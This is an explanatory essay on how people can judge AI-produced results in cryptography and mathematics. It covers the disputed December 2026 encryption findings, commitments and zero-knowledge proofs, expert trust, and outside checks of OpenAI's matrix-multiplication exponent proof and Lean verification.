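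Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then backed the claim. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said the agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Outsiders can't tell whether British cryptographers worked through the attack themselves, which would make their confirmation valuable, or relied on the American assessment, in which case it adds little.

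The companies' plans are also evidence. Both say they had planned to switch their own systems several years from now but will now do it in the first half of 2027. Moving the date up is expensive, so they presumably take the weaknesses seriously. But a company might do the same whether an attack cost a thousand dollars or a billion, so outsiders can't work out the cost of an attack from these plans alone.

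Other people tried to work out the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the programming language Go, studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to look for (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). Much of the encryption on the web is based on elliptic curves, and the list included all of them except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The NSA still accepted RSA as a stopgap, so Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, including the very common P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

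This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The NSA described the listed algorithms as ones its existing guidelines don't approve, so P-256 might be there for old reasons. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other hints, which don't all agree. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They often call a system broken if any attack beats its intended strength, even an impractical one. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

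### The lattice papers that anyone could read

On November 30, Anthropic had published separate AI-made results about lattice cryptography. Lattices are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Anthropic's main result was a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in far fewer steps than people expected, provided the lattices are large enough.

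Outsiders could still work out what the finding meant for the actual standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using the new attack on even the smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need far less computation, and even those are well beyond what anyone can run.

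A faster algorithm can be useless in practice. Suppose an old attack takes $2^{n/2}$ steps and a new one takes $2^{20(\log_2 n)^2}$, where $n$ measures the size of the lattice.

| Size $n$ | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{128}$ | $2^{1280}$ |
| 16,384 | $2^{8192}$ | $2^{3920}$ |

The new attack does better only for the larger lattice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n$ at 256 and become stronger by combining more pieces of that size, so their stronger versions are no closer to the sizes at which the new attack would do better.

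NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, reached a similar conclusion the day after publication. Anyone who distrusts these reviewers can read the papers and redo the estimate. The review group expects somebody to improve the attack soon and urges NIST to standardize alternatives that rely on different mathematics.

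Formal verification couldn't have replaced this work, because somebody had to calculate what the theorem meant for systems in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that a formally verified proof doesn't necessarily establish the security implications people attribute to it.

### Solving problems that somebody else chose

People can show that they have a method, without revealing it, by solving problems that others set. In 1535 two Italian mathematicians, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia, each set the other thirty problems. All of Fior's problems could be reduced to equations of the form $x^3 + px = q$, which Fior's teacher had secretly learned to solve. Tartaglia found a method of his own shortly before the deadline and solved all thirty.

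Anyone could check such an answer by putting it back into the equation. For $x^3 + 6x = 20$, the answer 2 gives 8 + 12 = 20. Tartaglia might have guessed the answer to one easy equation, but he was unlikely to answer thirty of a rival's questions correctly without a general method. He kept the method secret until 1539, when he told it to Gerolamo Cardano, who published it six years later.

The factors of RSA-896 answered a public challenge in the same way. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic answered a different kind of challenge (Valsorda, 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). The designers of P-256 and related curves had started from arbitrary 20-byte numbers called seeds, and nobody knew where the seeds came from. The usual story was that an NSA mathematician had hashed some English sentences and forgotten them. Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer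 in 2023.

Anthropic's researchers found that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda rewrote the generator to verify this. A year has only about 32 million seconds, while there are about $10^{48}$ possible seeds, so a match by luck is virtually impossible. This answer revealed the whole discovery, unlike Tartaglia's answers, which revealed almost nothing.

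An outsider could test a company's claim to have a secret attack on the elliptic curve P-256 by publishing a public key and asking the company for the matching private key. The public key is a point on the curve, and the private key is the number of times you have to add a standard starting point to itself to get there. Checking the company's answer takes a fraction of a second.

If the outsider picked the private key first, though, other people might suspect that the outsider had leaked it. Calculating the point from next week's lottery numbers would be better, because nobody would know its private key in advance. A correct reply would then convince everyone that the company could break P-256. But the company would need an attack practical enough to run, and would have to admit which algorithm it could attack.

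### Fixing a text and a date

A user who can't reveal anything yet can still commit to what they will reveal later. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as a jumble of letters, so that he could later prove he was first without telling his rivals what he had seen. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a Latin sentence about two moons of Mars. As this shows, the letters of an anagram can fit more than one claim, so a dishonest astronomer could wait and choose the sentence that turned out to be true.

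A hash commitment avoids this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, such as 64 letters and digits. With a good hash function, nobody can find two texts that give the same string. The user hashes the text together with a long random number and publishes only the string. Later, the user publishes the text and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published string.

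The random number keeps the text hidden. Without it, an outsider could hash "P-256 is broken", "RSA is broken" and a few thousand similar sentences until one matched.

A commitment shows that a text existed by a certain date, but not that the text is true. A user can also mislead people by making many commitments and opening only one. For example, someone who commits separately to each of the 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses can always reveal a correct prediction. Avni and colleagues, who want AI systems to supply machine-checkable proofs, propose recording each commitment on a ledger from which nobody can delete entries. An auditor could then count the commitments made under the user's name, but might miss any made under other names.

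Anthropic and OpenAI didn't include a commitment in their December statement. A hash of each company's technical report would have revealed nothing, and would have let outsiders check later what the companies had that day. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, Buckmaster and Alpöge could have proved how far they had got before OpenAI started work if they had published a hash of their draft in August, though they couldn't have proved whether OpenAI had heard about their work.

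### Proving a fact and revealing nothing else

Sometimes the user wants to convince somebody of a result now, while keeping the method secret. In 1985, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed that a person can prove a fact without revealing anything else. They called this a zero-knowledge proof.

Suppose Ana is colour-blind and has a red pen and a green pen that look the same to her. Ben says they are different colours. To test this, Ana holds one pen in each hand, puts them behind her back and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows Ben the pens and asks whether she swapped them. If the pens are really identical, Ben can only guess, and he will be right half the time. The chance of 20 right answers in a row is

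$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. After 20 right answers, Ana can be confident that Ben sees a difference. She still doesn't know which pen is red, because Ben tells her only whether she swapped them, which she knew already.

If Ana films the test and shows the film to Carl, he has no reason to be convinced, because Ana and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand and made the same film with two identical pens. Carl is in much the same position as someone who reads another person's list of Miller–Rabin rounds. The evidence depends on the coin tosses being secret and random, and only Ana knows that they were.

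The possibility of a fake film is also why the proof reveals so little. Ana could have written out the whole exchange without Ben's help, so his answers can't have taught her anything except that he can tell the pens apart. Such a proof can be useful to a company that wants to convince one government agency without giving it evidence to pass on.

### Letting everyone check the proof

To convince the public, Ben needs a test in which he can't know the questions in advance but nobody has to keep them secret. In one such test, Ben has coloured the points of a network with three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. He wants to prove that such a colouring exists without revealing it.

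1. Ben shuffles the three colours at random, perhaps turning every red point blue, and publishes a separate commitment to the colour of each point.
2. Ana picks a link.
3. Ben opens the commitments for the two ends of that link, and Ana confirms that the colours differ.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one link has the same colour at both ends. In a network with 100 links, Ana has at least a 1% chance of picking a bad link each round. After 1,400 rounds, the chance that she has never picked one is below one in a million. Ben reshuffles the colours before every round, so she only ever sees two different colours chosen at random.

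Ana's choices only need to be unpredictable when Ben makes his commitments, not secret. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir realized in 1986 that a hash function could therefore replace the checker. Ben prepares the commitments for every round at once, hashes them together and uses the result to pick the links. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the colours he opens, without having met Ben or trusting Ana. This is called a non-interactive proof, and unlike the film of the pens, it is transferable.

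However, Ben can now retry in private. If each attempt to cheat has a one-in-a-million chance of success, his computer can make millions of attempts and publish one that works. More rounds solve this problem, since 8,800 of them reduce the chance of success on each attempt to below 1 in $10^{38}$. The proof also depends on the hash function being sound, which is somewhat harder to assume if the claim is that an AI system has started to break cryptography.

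The colouring puzzle matters because a computer can, in principle, turn any claim with a checkable certificate into a colouring puzzle. That includes the claim that a particular theorem has a proof, up to a given length, that Lean would accept. The network to be coloured would be enormous, but more efficient methods use similar ideas. A company could therefore prove, without revealing its algorithm, that the algorithm breaks P-256 in a certain number of steps.

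But the checker has to know what the company is proving. A zero-knowledge proof that P-256 is weak can hide the attack, but it still reveals that P-256 is weak, which Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to confirm. They could hide which system is weak by proving that they had the private key for at least one of ten challenges, each from a different system. This too would work only if the attack were practical for them to run.

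### Letting a few people see everything

Confidential review is the simplest alternative. The user shows all the details to reviewers, who publish only their conclusion. Anthropic did this with the lattice results, sharing them with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group on November 16. For two weeks, everyone else would have had to rely on those reviewers. The group then published its assessment on the same day as the papers, so anyone could check both the reviewers' reasoning and Anthropic's.

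A confidential review can convince people who trust the reviewers, but that trust makes sense only if the reviewers are competent, have access to everything that matters, and are free to publish an unfavourable verdict. They must also explain what they checked. Whitehouse's word "valid", for example, could mean that the mathematics is correct, or that somebody has used the attack on a realistic system.

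The reviews of the December findings look weak by this standard. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Their silence is therefore not evidence that they agree with the official account. He adds that many cryptographers mistrust the NSA, which both protects and breaks codes and so has its own reasons to want secrecy.

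A better arrangement would let a panel like the lattice reviewers see the findings and publish a page about them under the members' own names. The reviewers could say roughly how much computation the attack takes and whether it needs a quantum computer, without describing how it works. Even this might cause some alarm. According to Knodel, the review group's new website, which listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement, fed rumours of a disaster before Anthropic published the lattice papers.

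### How much to publish, and when

There is a strong case for keeping the method secret for now. One update can often fix a software bug, but nobody can repair a weakness in the mathematics, so the owners of every affected system have to replace the algorithm, which can take years. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Publishing an attack that needs little computing power would expose those messages at once, and no upgrade could protect them.

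Goldwasser accepts delays in disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make similar discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Two companies have already found weaknesses separately, which supports her argument, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

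Keeping the names of the algorithms secret is harder to justify. Defenders need to know what to replace first, and Soghoian worries that without clear information they will rush into upgrades that cost more and take important systems offline. Secrecy also lets rumours spread. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks some early rumours came from people misreading a prediction by computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrency prices plunged and that an official told people not to hoard food.

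Hiding the names probably doesn't delay attackers much, because any advice specific enough to help defenders will give attackers a similar hint. The best argument for hiding them comes from the Navier–Stokes dispute. OpenAI started its effort after hearing that somebody had solved a famous problem, and a hostile government might likewise spend heavily on attacking P-256 if it knew that an attack existed. But a hostile government can also read the NSA's advisory, and Valsorda published a plausible guess the day the advisory came out.

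Future findings may be even harder for outsiders to assess. On December 7, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) relayed a report that the agency was considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) says that the rules could require security clearances and let the NSA see findings first, and that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work.

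Such rules could also hide failed attacks, which are useful evidence. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Governments and companies are now hurrying to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which merit trust largely because capable people have tried to break them and published the results.

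## When people who cannot check may still rely on a result

Almost everyone who uses ML-KEM will trust it because other people have tried to break it, without reading those people's papers. The same will be true of AI-made results in general, since few people will ever run a proof checker, rerun an analysis or repeat an experiment. Hardwig argued that it can be rational to rely on somebody else's reasons, but a layperson still has to decide whose reasons to trust.

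### Evidence a layperson can use

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how someone who can't follow the arguments can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' opinions of the two, including formal qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

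Suppose a company announces that its AI has proved a famous conjecture and that the proof is "verified", but a mathematician says the announcement is exaggerated.

The arguments themselves probably won't help a layperson, because, as Goldman concedes, they mostly consist of statements only experts can assess. He suggests that a layperson can still notice when one side rebuts every objection and the other side can't. Levy (2026) weakens this suggestion in *Social Epistemic Warrant?* by pointing out that people who can't tell a good objection from a bad one can't judge the replies either. In the AlphaChip dispute, both sides had an answer to almost everything. But a layperson can ask useful questions that need no mathematics, such as whether the Lean files are public, whether anyone outside the company has run them, and whether they cover the main theorem or only a corollary, as with Lech's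 conjecture.

Agreement from other experts is easy to overrate. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if, given what the first person said, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a mathematician endorses 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, her endorsement multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by nine. A journalist who repeats all her endorsements, or a random 40% of them, does not change the odds any further. Similarly, a hundred articles reporting that a proof was "verified in Lean" may all be based on the same press release.

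The second expert doesn't have to start from scratch, though. Goldman also counts someone who goes through the first expert's reasons, looks for faults the first expert missed, and ends up agreeing.

It is hard to judge who is qualified to vouch for a "verified" proof because it takes two kinds of expert, a Lean programmer for the check and a specialist in the subject for the formal statement. Even a Fields Medalist might not notice that the Lean code had redefined the plus sign.

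Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The difference doesn't show that anyone lied, or even which group was closer to the truth. But a company that sells AI has a similar reason to describe its results generously, so a layperson should give more weight to confirmation from a competitor or an academic the company doesn't pay.

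Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Laypeople can therefore learn to trust astronomers by watching their predictions come true. Mathematics offers fewer such checks, but anyone can multiply the factors of RSA-896 to check the factorization. Lean has a decent record too, since none of the soundness bugs found in 2026 had undermined a theorem that mathematicians relied on.

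OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. The company withdrew three of its 722 mathematics papers within a day, but a low count of known errors is reassuring only if people have looked for them.

### If it were wrong, I would have heard

Laypeople often infer that something hasn't happened because they haven't heard about it. A fan who has heard nothing about a star player leaving the team reasonably concludes that the player is still there. Sanford Goldberg defends this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), but only under certain conditions. Pedersen and Kallestrup list five in *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (2013). Roughly, somebody must be covering the subject, their coverage must be reliable, they must have had enough time, they must have reported nothing, and the listener must be someone a report would have reached.

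In an opinion piece in the Illinois Times, Goldberg gives an example of a failure. A friend denied that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, reasoning that he would have heard about it if it had. It had fallen, but the news had given it little coverage.

How much silence is worth depends mostly on the chance that somebody looked. Take 1,000 AI-made results, each with a 10% chance of containing a serious error. Anyone who checks a wrong result finds the error 90% of the time and announces it, and nobody raises false alarms. If $q$ is the chance that somebody checked a given result, then

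$$\text{risk of error after silence} = \frac{0.1\,(1 - 0.9q)}{1 - 0.09q}.$$

| Chance that somebody looked | Wrong results exposed | Wrong results still standing | Risk for a result nobody has criticized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 20% | 18 | 82 | 8.4% |
| 50% | 45 | 55 | 5.8% |
| 95% | about 86 | about 14 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

At 20%, hearing of no errors is almost no evidence that the result is correct. Even the 1.6% holds only if news of every error reaches the reader. If only half of it does, the risk in that row rises to 6%.

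A result that people can check is less trustworthy than one that they have checked. The difference nearly disappears if the check takes a second and the claim is famous, as with a factorization of RSA-896, because somebody is bound to run the check. The difference is large if the check takes 500 gigabytes of memory or a month of a specialist's time.

The table also suggests an easy way to reduce readers' risk, which is to announce when a check of a paper finds nothing wrong. If the checker tells nobody, readers who think there was only a 20% chance that anyone looked face an 8.4% risk of error. Announcing the check lowers that risk to 1.1%.

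Levy extends Goldberg's idea to objections. If a stranger claims in a video to have refuted a well-known scientific finding, a layperson may ignore the claim without hearing a rebuttal, because a good objection would have changed experts' minds and the change would have made the news. He admits that this doesn't work for small details or obscure topics. If geologists revised the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, most people would never hear about it. Similarly, a flaw in one lemma of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper probably wouldn't make headlines, although a fatal flaw in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would.

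### Who has the time and a reason to look

AI can increase the number of papers much faster than universities can train people to read them. Suppose each paper in a field starts with a 10% risk of error, and the field's specialists can carefully read 300 papers a year. If the field produces 300 papers, each can have one reader, and the risk falls to 1.1% for a paper in which the reader finds no error. If AI raises the number to 3,000 and the specialists choose which to read at random, a paper with no reported error still has a 9.2% risk.

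In practice, people who can check papers read the ones on famous problems, the ones they want to use in their own work, and the ones short enough to finish. The absence of reported errors is therefore good evidence for a few results and very poor evidence for the rest. An average error rate for the whole collection can lead people to trust those few results too little and the rest too much.

Career incentives also discourage checking. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), proving theorems has for decades been the main measure of mathematical achievement in hiring and promotion. A mathematician will become known for finding a mistake in a celebrated proof, but may get little credit for spending a month confirming an obscure lemma.

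It isn't obvious who should pay instead. The AI companies have the money, but they also benefit most from a favourable verdict. Lending Buzzard a machine, as Anthropic did, does no harm, because anyone can repeat a Lean check. Paying a specialist for an opinion on an unformalized proof is more awkward, because readers can't check the opinion for themselves. A company could reduce the problem by paying into a fund and letting somebody else choose the papers and reviewers.

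Readers are also more likely to report some problems than others. A sign error is easy to point out, and OpenAI acted on one within a day. But a mathematician who gets lost on page 30 of a badly written proof usually stops reading, and to everyone else this looks the same as a careful reading that found nothing. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the written proofs in OpenAI's October release "impenetrable". If this is right, a lack of complaints about those papers is even weaker evidence than the number of readers would suggest.

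### A matrix multiplication proof that people did check

Specialists did look closely at one of OpenAI's results. The usual way to multiply two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ arithmetic operations, and Strassen's 1969 method takes about $n^{2.81}$. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the smallest power that any method can approach. Decades of work had shown that $\omega$ is below 2.3712. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

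The proof had a Lean version and was only 13 pages long, but *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's results, describes it as non-constructive, meaning that it showed faster methods exist but did not provide one.

Within three weeks, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) had rewritten the argument. It extended OpenAI's bound from matrices of complex numbers to matrices over every field, meaning any number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. It also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed on October 27. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a self-contained proof with an explicit algorithm. In November,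 *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave a simplified proof, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gave another.

Pass's starting point, which generalizes a step in OpenAI's proof, needs only school algebra. To multiply 5 by each of 2, 3 and 4, pack the three numbers into two polynomials, $2 - 3z$ and $3 - 4z$. Multiplying each by 5 gives $10 - 15z$ and $15 - 20z$. Then multiply the second of these by $z$ and add it to the first:

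$$(10 - 15z) + z(15 - 20z) = 10 - 20z^2.$$

The middle terms cancel, which leaves 5 × 2 = 10 and 5 × 4 = 20. The remaining product, 15, is in the first polynomial. This saves nothing yet, because it takes four coefficients to get three products. But the sum has no $z$ term, and that empty place can hold a fourth product. To get 5 × 6 as well, add $6\varepsilon z$ to the first polynomial at the start, where $\varepsilon$ is a symbol that the algorithm removes at the end. The sum becomes

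$$10 + 30\varepsilon z - 20z^2,$$

and the fourth product, 30, is the number in front of $\varepsilon z$.

In general, the trick gets $c + 2$ products from $c$ multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Pass applies it repeatedly in many variables, and then converts the savings into a method for multiplying matrices. For each whole number $c$ from 2 up, this reaches any exponent above

$$\frac{3}{2} \cdot \frac{\log\left(1 + \frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1 + \frac{2}{c}\right)}.$$

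For $c = 2$, as in the example, the formula gives 3, which is no better than the usual method. For $c = 10$ it gives about 2.367, which is below the old record, and for $c = 100$ about 2.261. As $c$ grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because it would be worth using only for absurdly large matrices.

All these people started from OpenAI's ideas, so their proofs aren't independent the way two separate experiments are. But they meet Goldman's weaker condition, since anyone who rebuilds an argument in different terms is likely to get stuck where the original is wrong. Pass also avoids the abstract theory that OpenAI used, so a mistake in that part of OpenAI's paper wouldn't affect his proof. For a layperson, papers by several specialists under their own names are very good evidence, even without the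 Lean check.

OpenAI's next result could be checked by outsiders, but there was no sign at first that any had done so. On November 24 the company released a 111-page paper proving that no method can beat 9/4, so $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. It supplied a Lean proof and a short challenge file for Comparator. Six days later, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) found no report that any outsider had run the check or that any specialist had assessed the paper. Maier had read the challenge file but had not built the proof. At that point, the lack of objections was very little evidence that the result was correct.

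*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), updated on December 5, reports that the website's team rebuilt the Lean code and that two checkers, one of them nanoda, accepted it. An outsider has therefore checked the formal theorem, but the audit lists human peer review of the paper as still open. Maier notes that the Lean version covers only methods without division, while the paper allows division. The difference is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that avoiding division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

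### Whether trusting Lean is an appeal to authority

Some mathematicians think that even a Lean check leaves something important undone. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes theorems verified in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know OpenAI's results until he has studied them and convinced himself of them.

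Friedman takes his standard from Descartes, who wanted to accept only what survives every doubt. Friedman's example, borrowed from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. If you try to picture a line that crosses three times, you fail, and failing both convinces you and teaches you something about circles. Friedman also cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when forced to. The proof assistant Lean can mechanize the skeptic's part, but a person who reads that a proof is "verified" has not gone through the dialogue.

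Friedman is largely right about someone who only reads the word "verified", since that person is trusting whoever ran the check. Someone who runs Lean on a statement they understand is instead relying on a tool, much as people rely on a calculator. The appeal to authority doesn't make the belief unreasonable in either case. Levy points out that experts must also trust others for much of what they believe, so by Friedman's standard mathematicians would know few of the theorems they use.

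It seems better to treat correctness and understanding as separate benefits, roughly as Avigad and colleagues do. In their view, Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem and few people will use the code. But they think the Lean check of the Navier–Stokes result mattered a great deal, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible and mathematicians had no other good reason to believe the theorem.

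A layperson mainly needs a result to be correct. An engineer who relies on a theorem, for example, is no safer because someone finds its proof illuminating. But understanding a proof can lead to further correct results. Lean could confirm OpenAI's 9/4 bound for complex numbers, but people had to understand the argument to notice that it works over every field and to find out how far the method can go.

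### Giving people a reason to check

The *Leiden Declaration* asks researchers to take responsibility for their AI-assisted results. This would help laypeople by giving them a named person to question, whose record they can look up. OpenAI's October papers don't name anyone; as Friedman complains, the only author they list is "OpenAI". But neither the declaration nor the Advisory Group's requests to the companies would create more time for checking.

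The Harvard summit, where 32 mathematicians met on October 22 and 23, 2026, dealt more directly with incentives. Harvard CMSA's report says mathematicians will have to stop placing the most value on being first to prove a result, particularly if AI can produce the proof with little work. It recommends that hiring and promotion committees reward people who explain results, formalize them or maintain shared projects, and it counts turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution. It also recommends that papers cite whichever account of a result will help readers most. If these recommendations were followed, Pass and the others could earn career credit for their work on OpenAI's proof, and a paper that uses the 9/4 bound might cite one of them.

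Under the Harvard proposals, a paper's authors should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, unless it specifies who did what. The proposals state that "neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility".

These changes would probably bring more readers to important results. They would do less for obscure papers that nobody wants to explain, and the benefit will come gradually because committees are slow to change their habits. A department that wanted more checking could also give credit to people who sign a report that they went through a result and found no errors, since they now receive almost no credit for it.

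Avigad and colleagues want to formalize nearly all of mathematics, but they warn against doing it as fast as possible. They propose a coordinated effort to build shared libraries that both people and AI systems can use. Their warning comes from experience with the sphere-packing formalization. After Math Inc.'s AI completed it, the original team tried to clean up the code, then decided it was easier to discard it and start again, still with help from AI.

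They make a good case for shared libraries, which also help people who will never open one. If a thousand theorems each come with a private definition of the same object, somebody has to read a thousand definitions. If the theorems all use one definition from a library, many people have a reason to look at it, and a mistake in it will probably cause trouble for one of them. But their claim that a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than none seems too strong. Axiom found 96 errors in published papers through its work on the classification of finite simple groups, and those corrections are useful even if nobody reuses the code.
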